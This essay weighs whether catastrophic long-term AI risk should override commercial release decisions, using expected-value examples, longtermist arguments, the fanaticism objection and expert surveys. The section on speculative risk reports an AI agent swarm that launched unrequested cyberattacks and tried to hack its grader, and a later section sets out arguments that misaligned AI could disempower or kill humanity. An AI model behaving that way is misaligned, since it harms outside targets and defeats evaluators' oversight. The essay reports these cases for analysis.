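# Whether catastrophic long-term AI risk should override near-term commercial decisions

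## The choice AI companies face, and what overriding would mean

In November 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models, were arguing over models they had already built. Some wanted to keep the strongest ones inside the company, and others wanted to stop training new ones. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) bases this account on more than two dozen people who knew of the debates. They said many employees no longer thought the newest models were safe to release. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market days earlier.

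The argument is part of a wider dispute over whether the chance of AI destroying or disempowering humanity should take precedence over commercial value when the two conflict. Some people think it should, while others say nobody can estimate that chance well enough to justify giving up products and revenue. The chief executives of both companies have publicly warned of the danger while competing to build stronger models. Umoh pointed out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that a warning must at some point lead a company to act differently. How much a company must change depends on what "override" means, and people use the word for at least three rules that can lead to opposite decisions about the same release.

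### The decisions at stake

A frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models, has to decide whether and when to train the next one. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it moved from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's behaviour and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

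Once a model exists, the company can sell it, restrict who may use it, or keep it for its own staff. Keeping it internal costs revenue and removes only some of the danger, since staff may still use it on the company's own systems and research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Companies also divide computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes telling the public how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took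 about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

A figure like that depends on how the company classifies its research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even when it also improves safety. In their made-up examples, capability research takes 66% of computing power at a company that is racing and 20% at one that has slowed down, where serving customers takes 51%. The slower company may well earn more this quarter than the racing one, but it gives up a stronger model next year. The choice between "safety" and "profit" is therefore sometimes a choice between safety and future market position.

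Safeguards also have a commercial cost. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking will refuse some security professionals doing legitimate work, and those customers can switch to a competitor.

The last decision is how to raise capital and what to promise investors. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to sell shares at valuations of several trillion dollars and under pressure to justify those valuations with a steady run of better models. She cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Investors who supply that money expect a return, so a company that takes it is less free to hold a product back later.

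### What the danger is

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. People could survive such a loss, perhaps comfortably, but they could never again decide what happens to them.

Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, may not be enough to keep people in control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued in part that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it went far beyond their understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in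 Control*).

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, so it comes in degrees. Amodei (2026) described it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as already starting across the industry. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the thing to avoid is "recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

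Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. As a small example, Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports pacing but rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

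### Three meanings of "override"

Suppose a company has finished training a model. It can release the model now, or hold it for six months while its safety staff work on it. Waiting would cost $10 billion in profit. The staff estimate that releasing the model now has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to human extinction, and that six months of work would remove this risk. The numbers are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that six months of work would remove all the risk.

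Under **absolute priority**, the strongest form of override, no commercial gain can justify any increase in catastrophic risk. A company would hold back a model whose release increased that risk at all, even if waiting cost $10 trillion.

Under a **risk ceiling**, a company makes decisions on commercial grounds unless the estimated risk reaches a fixed limit, at which point avoiding the risk takes priority. For example, if the limit is 1 in 10,000 per release and a model's estimated risk is 1 in 100,000, the company can release it.

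Under **weighing**, catastrophic risk enters the same calculation as commercial value and wins when its expected cost is larger. Here the company needs the idea of expected value: take the value of each possible outcome, multiply it by its probability, and add up the results. It therefore has to put a price on extinction. At $1 million for each of roughly 8 billion people, the loss comes to $8 quadrillion. If holding the model counts as zero, the expected value of releasing it now is

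(0.99999 × $10 billion) − (0.00001 × $8 quadrillion) ≈ $10 billion − $80 billion = −$70 billion.

The company holds back the model, but that decision depends on the staff's estimate of the risk. The break-even point is a chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 800,000. If the staff had estimated 1 in a million, the expected loss would have been $8 billion, less than the profit at stake, and a company that weighs risk against profit would have released the model.

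| Estimated chance of extinction from immediate release | Expected loss | Absolute priority | Ceiling of 1 in 10,000 | Weighing against $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $8 billion | hold | release | release |
| 1 in 100,000 | $80 billion | hold | release | hold |
| 1 in 1,000 | $8 trillion | hold | hold | hold |

Weighing is the weakest form of override in the sense that it puts a price on catastrophe and gives it no special standing. It is not always the most permissive, as the middle row shows. But for a gain of more than $8 trillion, a company that weighs would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, which the ceiling forbids.

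The answer also depends heavily on whose losses the company counts. If it is worth $1 trillion and considers only its shareholders' money, the most it can lose is $1 trillion, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $10 million. That is 0.1% of the $10 billion at stake commercially. Weighing the risk against the commercial stake overrides commercial judgement only if the company also counts losses to everyone else.

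Companies have made statements that lean towards each rule, without quite adopting any. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. That sounds like absolute priority, but it treats both outcomes as certain and gives no guidance about a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing control. A company that followed absolute priority literally would accept no increase in risk, so it could hardly release a frontier model if Amodei is right that developers can make the risks very small but never zero.

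OpenAI's proposal for the industry is closer to a ceiling. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that it would require safeguards before each step up in capability. Because the limits apply to what a model can do, companies don't need to agree on the probability of catastrophe, but the ceiling is only as good as the link between measured capability and danger. Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is a modest example of weighing safety against commercial interests. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist published internal measurements of the company's progress, having judged that the urgency of shared safety measures "outweighed" the help this gave to competitors.

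### In what sense the risk is speculative

No AI system has ever caused an existential catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. It is fair to call the risk "speculative" in this sense, but the probability could still be high or low.

In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can pursue aims their developers did not intend, and can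 break rules to do it. But even the outcome Amodei fears is far from extinction or a permanent loss of control, and the case that AI could go that far rests on argument rather than on evidence of this kind.

Unlike weather forecasters, the people who estimate this risk can also change it. Amodei objects to treating AI as a dice roll with a fixed probability of disaster, since the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A number such as 1 in 100,000 therefore means little until someone says what the company will do in the meantime. Revenue five years out is uncertain too, although investors can at least compare forecasts with other companies' records.

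How close the danger is depends partly on how capable models already are. As of December 2026 nobody has built superintelligence, and even the companies' unreleased models do not surpass people in virtually every field, according to Mills. But they are extraordinary in some fields, and an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. At METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The models' judgement lags behind. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff did not find a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam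 (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what models can do, because the length of task they imply a model can finish, at an 80% success rate, is 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own internal work. Even so, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI's own help, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

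### What the argument for override needs

The invented example assumed away two difficulties. Six months of work removed the whole risk, and no rival did anything in response. Without those assumptions, a company that weighs should hold its model only if

p × f × r × L > C

where the letters stand for the five premises of the argument:

1. **The size of the loss (L).** The figure of $8 quadrillion counted only people alive today. Whether to count people who might live later is a moral question, and the answer can make L enormously larger.
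2. **Its probability (p).** If L is large enough, even a tiny p can dominate the calculation, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000,000.
3. **The cost of delay (C).** Lost profit is one part of it. Customers, and patients who might have benefited from faster research, also wait.
4. **What delay buys (f).** This is the share of the risk that the extra time removes. It could be close to zero if the safety staff have no promising work to do, or need a stronger model to do it on.
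5. **What rivals do (r).** This is the share of the improvement that survives once competitors have reacted. It could even be negative, if a less careful company takes the lead.

The last two can reverse the decision even if the estimated danger stays the same. At a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, the expected loss was $80 billion. If six months of work removes only a fifth of the risk, and rivals' reactions cancel half of that reduction, waiting is worth $8 billion. Waiting still costs $10 billion, so the company that weighs costs against benefits now releases its model.

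A stricter rule still depends on some of the five premises. Someone who believes in absolute priority can ignore the size of C but must still show that holding back lowers the risk. A ceiling requires a trustworthy estimate of p or a proxy for it. Under any of the three rules, someone inside the company must have the authority to act on the answer when investors would prefer a different one.

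## The argument that the size of the loss should decide

If L is big enough, it can settle the inequality almost regardless of the other four premises. On the impersonal view, people who will exist only if humanity survives also count, so L becomes astronomically large. On the person-affecting view, the only people who count are those who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses, so L stays near the $8 quadrillion of the invented example. Even a loss of that size may justify large sacrifices.

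### Counting everyone who might live

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the impersonal version its best-known form in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with what looks like an argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling them.

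Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose, as a round figure, that a settled universe would produce value at a steady rate for one billion years. A year's delay loses a billionth of that value, and extinction loses all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth

0.01 × 1 billion years = 10 million years of delay.

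By the same arithmetic, a six-month delay is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 2 billion. A company that reasoned this way would still weigh the risk against its profit, but L would be so large that it would hardly need to look at the profit, and its decisions would look as if the risk had absolute priority. Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a standard utilitarian, someone who wants to maximise total well-being.

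His later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) reached a similar result without assuming space travel. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, 10 quadrillion people will live in that time. Bostrom inferred that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives (quoted in Thorstad, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, 2023). At the $1 million per life used earlier, the break-even point for giving up $10 billion falls from a 1 in 800,000 chance of extinction to 1 in a trillion.

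Bostrom turned this into a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who follows it only has to ask which action makes catastrophe least likely, without comparing good futures with each other. If a delay made catastrophe more likely, perhaps by letting a careless rival take the lead, maxipok would require the company to hurry.

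The argument assumes that future lives will be worth living and that the value of a happy life doesn't depend on how many others there are or when it is lived. Bostrom thinks these assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. But a company that discounted future lives at 1% a year, as it might discount future revenue, would value a billion years of them about as much as 100 undiscounted years. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about one year instead of 10 million.

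Maxipok further assumes that possible futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls this assumption Dichotomy. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a longer Forethought paper, rejects maxipok because people can affect the long-term future in ways other than preventing catastrophe. For example, delaying AI might make extinction slightly less likely but let a repressive government shape the technology. Maxipok would justify that delay as long as the repression fell short of an existential catastrophe, however much worse it made the future.

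The impersonal argument also faces a political difficulty. Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that it would require people alive today to accept extreme sacrifices for even small cuts in risk. They conclude that a democratic government cannot base its policy on the argument. They also think governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

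### Counting only people alive today

An economist has worked out what ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies for AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of a statistical life. The figure reflects what people will give up to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. For a 1% risk of dying, the sum is

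1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person.

That is more than US GDP per person, about $85,000 a year. But it is a single payment to protect perhaps 40 remaining years of life, so Jones spreads it over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive. That comes to 5% to 10% of income a year.

This is what people would pay to remove the risk completely, but safety spending may not remove all of it. Jones therefore built a model in which a society divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. In his baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. No amount of spending can remove half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk only to 0.67%.

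Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a good deal:

| Assumption changed | Best annual spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5 |

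Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar prevents at least a dollar's worth of expected deaths. In Jones's baseline, it prevents about $3 worth. If the risk were 0.1%, it would prevent about 30 cents' worth, so the best amount to spend would be nothing. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks anywhere from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly where the risk was low and hard to reduce.

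So Jones makes a strong case for weighing catastrophic risk against other concerns, but not for giving it absolute priority. He assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In 2024 he had examined how much risk to accept in exchange for faster growth. His results also concern spending on the scale of governments. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, some seven times what Anthropic would spend annually on all its computing and infrastructure at its rate for the third quarter of 2026. A company can still conclude from Jones that protecting people alive today is enough to justify expensive precautions, provided that the risk is around 1% and the precautions work.

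### Losses that nobody can reverse

Software companies usually release a product, see what goes wrong and repair it. Nobody could repair the damage after extinction or a permanent loss of control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only when AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from getting them wrong. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.

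Waiting is valuable even when release seems worthwhile, because a company that waits can usually still release its model later. Suppose a model would earn $100 billion over its lifetime. Its developers are 99% sure that it is harmless, but there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that would create a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.001 × $8 quadrillion, or $80 billion. Releasing the model today is therefore worth an expected $20 billion, which is better than never releasing it.

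Now suppose that six months of tests would cost $10 billion and show for certain whether the flaw is there. The company would release a harmless model and scrap a flawed one, so waiting is worth

(0.99 × $90 billion) − (0.01 × $10 billion) = $89 billion.

Jones cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), who showed formally that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible.

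All of the gain from waiting comes from what the tests reveal. If they reveal nothing, the company has spent $10 billion and faces the same risk as before. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, since a company may never regain its lead and patients may die in the meantime. Irreversibility is a good reason to pay for information before taking a risk, but not to wait when nobody expects to learn anything.

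### Profits for a few and risks for everyone

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Pollution is the usual example, and the risk of extinction would be an extreme one. Suppose that 1 million people own equal shares in the company from the first invented example, which stands to make $10 billion from a release with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. Each owner gains $10,000. At $1 million per life, everyone on Earth, including the owners, bears an expected loss of $10. The owners still come out far ahead, but the expected loss to the rest of humanity totals about $80 billion.

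Owners who cared only about their own lives and money would approve of the release until the chance of extinction reached 1%. At that point the expected loss to everyone alive would be $80 trillion, 8,000 times the profit. Competition makes this worse. If five companies face the same choice, the five releases together carry an expected loss of $50 for each owner. Holding back their own company's model would save an owner only $10 and cost them $10,000. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem and note that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race because it would happen without him.

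Jones writes that there are "clearly huge externalities" to what AI companies do, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. But externalities can also be benefits. If the model in the example were worth $80 billion more to its users than they paid for it, releasing it would be a good bet for humanity. The externality argument is therefore a reason not to trust a company's profit as a measure of what is best, and a reason for outside rules, but it doesn't establish how strict those rules should be.

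### The case for prohibition

All these calculations change if the probability is close to 1. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues summarize the reasoning behind such fears. An AI system's goals come from training, not from developers writing them by hand, and nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to know what it would do in unfamiliar situations. An AI with goals that leave no place for human survival could kill everyone to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

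If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the case for restraint doesn't depend on concern for future generations or a theory of externalities, because the owner who stood to gain $10,000 would almost certainly die as a result. But by the same reasoning, one company's restraint saves no one if another builds the same thing. Scher and colleagues therefore propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban AI training above a fixed amount of computing, potentially for decades. They accept that this would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

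They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so their proposal doesn't depend on extinction being nearly certain. They compare the risk with nuclear power, where strict rules guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. At $1 million per life, a 10% chance of extinction is an expected loss of $800 trillion, about seven years of the world's economic output. This calculation makes a good case for a ban if the 10% figure is right and a ban would remove most of the risk. Some philosophers dispute the reasoning behind such figures. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that AI systems may end up with somewhat wrong goals, but finds no good argument that they would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity.

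In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Scher and colleagues reported that tens of thousands of people had signed, including researchers and public figures. The proposal resembles a risk ceiling without a number. It places the burden on developers to persuade scientists and the public that superintelligence is safe, rather than on critics to prove that it is dangerous. This avoids having to estimate p, but it sets no limit on how long the ban might last or how much might be lost because of it.

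### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Bostrom also described the best-known objection to reasoning from enormous stakes. In his paper *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a much larger reward. Pascal is almost certain that this is a lie. But if he thinks there is a 1 in a quadrillion chance that the mugger is honest, handing over the wallet becomes the better bet once the promised reward is worth more than a quadrillion wallets, and the mugger can keep raising the offer until it is.

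Sceptics see the impersonal argument as the same trick. If 10 quadrillion lives are at stake, a person can demand that a company give up $10 billion just by persuading it that its product has slightly more than a 1 in a trillion chance of ending humanity. Almost anyone could make that claim about almost any product, and no one could disprove it.

Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweigh any likely, ordinary one. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) illustrates this with a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to one will certainly save a person from malaria. The other does speculative physics, which has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Someone who maximises expected value must choose the physics, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

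Wilkinson thinks this is the right choice because every way of avoiding it leads to something worse. One popular remedy is to cap how much value can count, so that extra happy lives add less and less as the total approaches the cap. Whether a gamble is worth taking then depends on how much value the universe already contains, so a company might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding on a release. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends this argument against later objections. Wilkinson also doubts that anyone should trust their intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

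Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the alternatives are all uncomfortable. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life and can exchange it for one with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 such trades, the ticket offers an unimaginably long life, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹. Accepting every trade is reckless, but stopping at some point is timid, because it means turning down a vastly greater reward to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other way out is to deny that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C.

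Their result means that critics can't dismiss the impersonal argument just by calling it fanatical, since the critics' own rule for small probabilities will also have strange consequences somewhere. Recklessness is one of those consequences, so supporters of the argument can't claim that rationality requires them to accept every long shot. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, suggests that people can set the formula aside when the values become huge, because it breaks down there. This seems sensible for a company, which has to make some decision, but a company that does this can no longer claim that the size of L can decide the matter by itself.

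### How much future one rescue saves

Someone can accept both expected value and the impersonal view and still think that Bostrom's L is much too large. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that surviving one danger leaves humanity exposed to all the later ones. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and of almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

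Suppose people now cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. The chance of extinction falls by f × r, and getting through this century is worth v/r, so the gain is

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk started at 20% or at 2%, because a higher risk means there is more danger to prevent but also less future to save. This result is uncomfortable for people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value.

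Thorstad applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's 10 quadrillion future lives. With a 20% risk of extinction in each century, the expected number falls to 4 billion, fewer than the number of people alive today. Adding these future lives to the original example raises L from $8 quadrillion to $12 quadrillion and moves the break-even point from 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 1.2 million. If the risk stays that high, the impersonal view makes very little difference to a company's decision.

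Thorstad also thinks Bostrom's "millionth of one percentage point" sounds much smaller than it is. To have even that much chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to reduce its extinction risk to about 2 in a million per century. Population may also shrink on its own. He cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman.

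The main way to rescue Bostrom's conclusion is to suppose that humanity is in what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by safety. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, then in Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting safety are weak, because growing wisdom or wealth would have to reduce the risk enormously and soon.

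An aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from later dangers, a possibility Thorstad explicitly leaves aside. Even someone who gives it a 1% chance of securing Bostrom's full billion years should expect about 100 trillion future lives, which puts the break-even point at 1 in 10 billion. Thorstad's argument is therefore much weaker against people who think this transition decides humanity's future than against those who expect high risk to continue forever, where it is strong. However, the L that the first group needs depends on a hopeful scenario that nobody can check.

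### When the fanaticism objection applies

How much this matters for a release depends on how much the company's action lowers the chance of extinction. The table uses the same $10 billion of profit and $1 million per life.

| Cut in the chance of extinction from waiting | Value to people alive today | Value with 10 quadrillion future lives | What justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $80 trillion | $100 quintillion | people alive today are enough |
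| 1 in 100,000 | $80 billion | $100 quadrillion | people alive today are enough |
| 1 in 10 million | $800 million | $1 quadrillion | only future people |
| 1 in 100 billion | $80,000 | $100 billion | only future people |

The charge of fanaticism is misplaced when the risk is 1 in 100. People insure their houses against fires less likely than that, and Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. When the risk is 1 in 100,000, a company can still justify waiting without counting enormous numbers of future people, but it must trust the estimate.

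The objection is persuasive when the claimed reduction in risk is 1 in 100 billion. The case for waiting then depends entirely on counting people who may never exist, and no one could tell whether the delay lowers the risk by that amount or raises it. A rival's reaction, or a pandemic that the model might have helped to stop, could easily have a larger effect in the other direction.

There is no natural place to draw a line between these cases. Some philosophers would treat any probability below a threshold as zero, but their thresholds vary widely. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, and the philosopher Bradley Monton about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Ignoring small risks one at a time is also dangerous when there are many. A thousand releases, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, add up to a chance of about 1%. A company that rounded each one down to zero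 would accept a total risk that Jones thinks could justify spending a large part of GDP to reduce.

The relevant probability is also the amount by which the company's decision changes the risk, not the overall chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Someone may put the overall chance at 10%, as many researchers do, and still doubt that one company's decision changes it much. If a six-month delay removes a thousandth of that risk and rivals' reactions cancel nine tenths of the improvement, waiting lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which is worth $80 billion to people alive today. If rivals cancel 99.9% of it, the reduction is 1 in 10 million, which is worth $800 million to them, and a company that counts only people alive today should release the model.

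## How the chance of catastrophe is estimated, and how reliable the estimates are

A company needs some idea of how much risk there is to tell how much of it a delay removes. Many AI researchers put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at about 10%, but estimates range from below 1% to about 80%. People base these estimates on surveys, forecasting tournaments, arguments about how advanced AI would behave, and incidents involving today's systems.

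### What researchers say in surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2024 round, over half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly severe and permanent way. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that 72% also wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. A year earlier, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, so the 2024 result doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become much more worried.

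According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals for the 2023 round and paid those who took part about $50. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply. About 15% took the survey.

Each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question at random. The median answer was 5% for the version about AI advances in general, 5% for the version that added a limit of 100 years, and 10% for the version only about people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control of AI is just one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so the risk from it can't be higher than the risk from AI in general. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each answered only one version, but the change in wording doubled the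 median answer.

Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will arrive. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. The largest effect appeared in a different study, which gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers given as percentages. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would write 0% or 1%, not 5%.

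Critics also suspect that worried people are more likely to respond. Grace's best evidence against this is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they had no obvious reason to take a survey to push the number up. But this also means that the 5% doesn't come from people who have studied the question. Only about 10% of respondents called it a particular interest. The rest know a lot about building AI, but they can't infer from that what a superintelligence would do.

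Self-selection can matter in other groups. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it started. Researchers who were asked nearly the same question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%.

Another survey seems to contradict Grace's. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of researchers in the summer of 2024 what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use and 9% who named misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues think Grace's survey is wrong to treat researchers as able to predict the future. AI Impacts thinks O'Donovan's sample is worse, since only about 4% of those invited ended up in it.

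The two results are compatible. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance thinks it probably won't happen, and may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% reflects researchers' priorities, not a low estimate of the risk.

Some alarming figures are about much smaller disasters. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe in that study could mean 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses (which a single bad hurricane can cause) or severe damage to democracy or privacy.

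### How well forecasters have done

Organisers of forecasting tournaments can check at least some of the forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. They spent months trying to persuade each other, with little success. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

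Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions that had known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

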